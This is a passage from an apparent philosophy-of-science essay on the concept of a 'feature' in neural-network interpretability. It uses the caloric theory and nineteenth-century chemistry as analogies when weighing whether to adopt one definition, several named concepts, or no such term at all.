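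The caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed, was mistaken. A body should eventually run out of such a fluid, but in 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued. In the 1840s Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. By the early 1850s leading physicists had given up the idea that heat is conserved.

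Much of what physicists had learned with caloric survived. When hot and cold water mix, the hot water still loses as much heat as the cold water gains. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, who assumed that caloric is conserved, argued that an engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works. Physicists kept this conclusion and gave it a new proof. Thomson also assumed caloric in the first version of his absolute temperature scale, in 1848.

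Caloric fits the first premise fairly well, since researchers who shared the concept moved on to detailed theories. It also shows that researchers can settle on a concept that is wrong. If every interpretability researcher agreed that features are directions, their papers would be easier to compare, but networks might still compute in some other way.

### When results remain comparable

A defender of the argument can reply that researchers in all these cases had something settled to work with. Geneticists could count offspring with each trait. Chemists who wrote HO for water and those who wrote H₂O expected the same 8 grams of oxygen per gram of hydrogen, and could convert the first system's atomic weight for oxygen to the second's by doubling it. Even when thermometers gave different readings for the same body, they usually gave the same result for which of two bodies was hotter. Ampère's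 and Faraday's followers agreed about which way a needle would turn. Each group used its concepts precisely enough for others to compare its results with their own.

More data may not help resolve a dispute if researchers haven't defined the concept precisely enough for the question at hand. Examples include the dispute over brain scans and the question of whether the circular representation of weekdays counts against the linear representation hypothesis.

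This reply preserves part of the third premise. Theory is premature where researchers cannot compare their results, but within one field they may be able to compare results on some questions and not others. In the Othello model or a network that adds numbers, researchers know the possible contents and can test a theory about how the network stores them. Garg and colleagues can prove how many neurons a layer needs because they specify what it means to store and read a feature. A theory that predicts the total number of features in a commercial language model cannot be tested in a comparable way, because dictionaries of different sizes give different numbers. Stabilization in Steinle's sense would be enough for comparing results, but a theory can begin without it.

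### One definition, several terms or no word at all

If researchers agreed on a single definition of "feature", such as the one by Barez and colleagues, teams that disagreed about whether something is a feature would at least be applying the same conditions. But a broad definition would exclude very little, while a narrow one would rule out circles or uninterpretable directions before anyone knows how important they are. Researchers would also have to reinterpret older results. Nobody has the authority to impose a definition. The chemists at Karlsruhe could not settle atomic weights by discussion alone, and Cannizzaro persuaded people with a method that gave consistent numbers. No definition of a feature has that kind of support yet.

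Researchers could also keep several concepts and name each one, using "latent", "probe direction", "manifold" and "causal variable" instead of a general "feature". Williams and colleagues offer some support for this, because they doubt that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study the same organism as organs, cells or molecules without treating any level as the only correct one. On this view, the splitting of latents in larger SAEs is not necessarily a failure. Researchers would judge each decomposition by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what a network does.

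Using separate terms creates extra work whenever researchers need to relate one to another. A researcher who finds a probe direction for deception and a latent for deception has to show that they are connected, which people can currently assume because both are called features. That work may be worth doing anyway. A greater danger is that researchers will use pluralism to excuse conflicting results, since any two can be described as different perspectives. Pluralism is defensible only if each decomposition makes predictions that could fail. The new terms also may not last. Biologists kept "gene" instead of Benzer's three words once they had a theory that explained how his units were related. If the same happened to "feature", the separate terms would still have been useful in the meantime.

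Researchers could also stop using the word "feature" and report only what they measured, for example that a probe predicts the language of a text with a certain accuracy and that adding a vector changes the language of the answer. Favela and Machery note that neuroscientists already have causal and informational terms that could replace "representation", though they expect that eliminating the word would have drawbacks or even be impracticable. In interpretability, researchers would lose a convenient way to talk about mistakes. If a model places a city in the wrong country, they would like to say that it represents the location incorrectly, but a description of causes and correlations does not specify what the correct content would have been. They would also lose a word that has guided their search, since they trained SAEs in the hope of finding a model's features. They would probably need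 a substitute, and the obvious candidate, "representation", has much the same problem.
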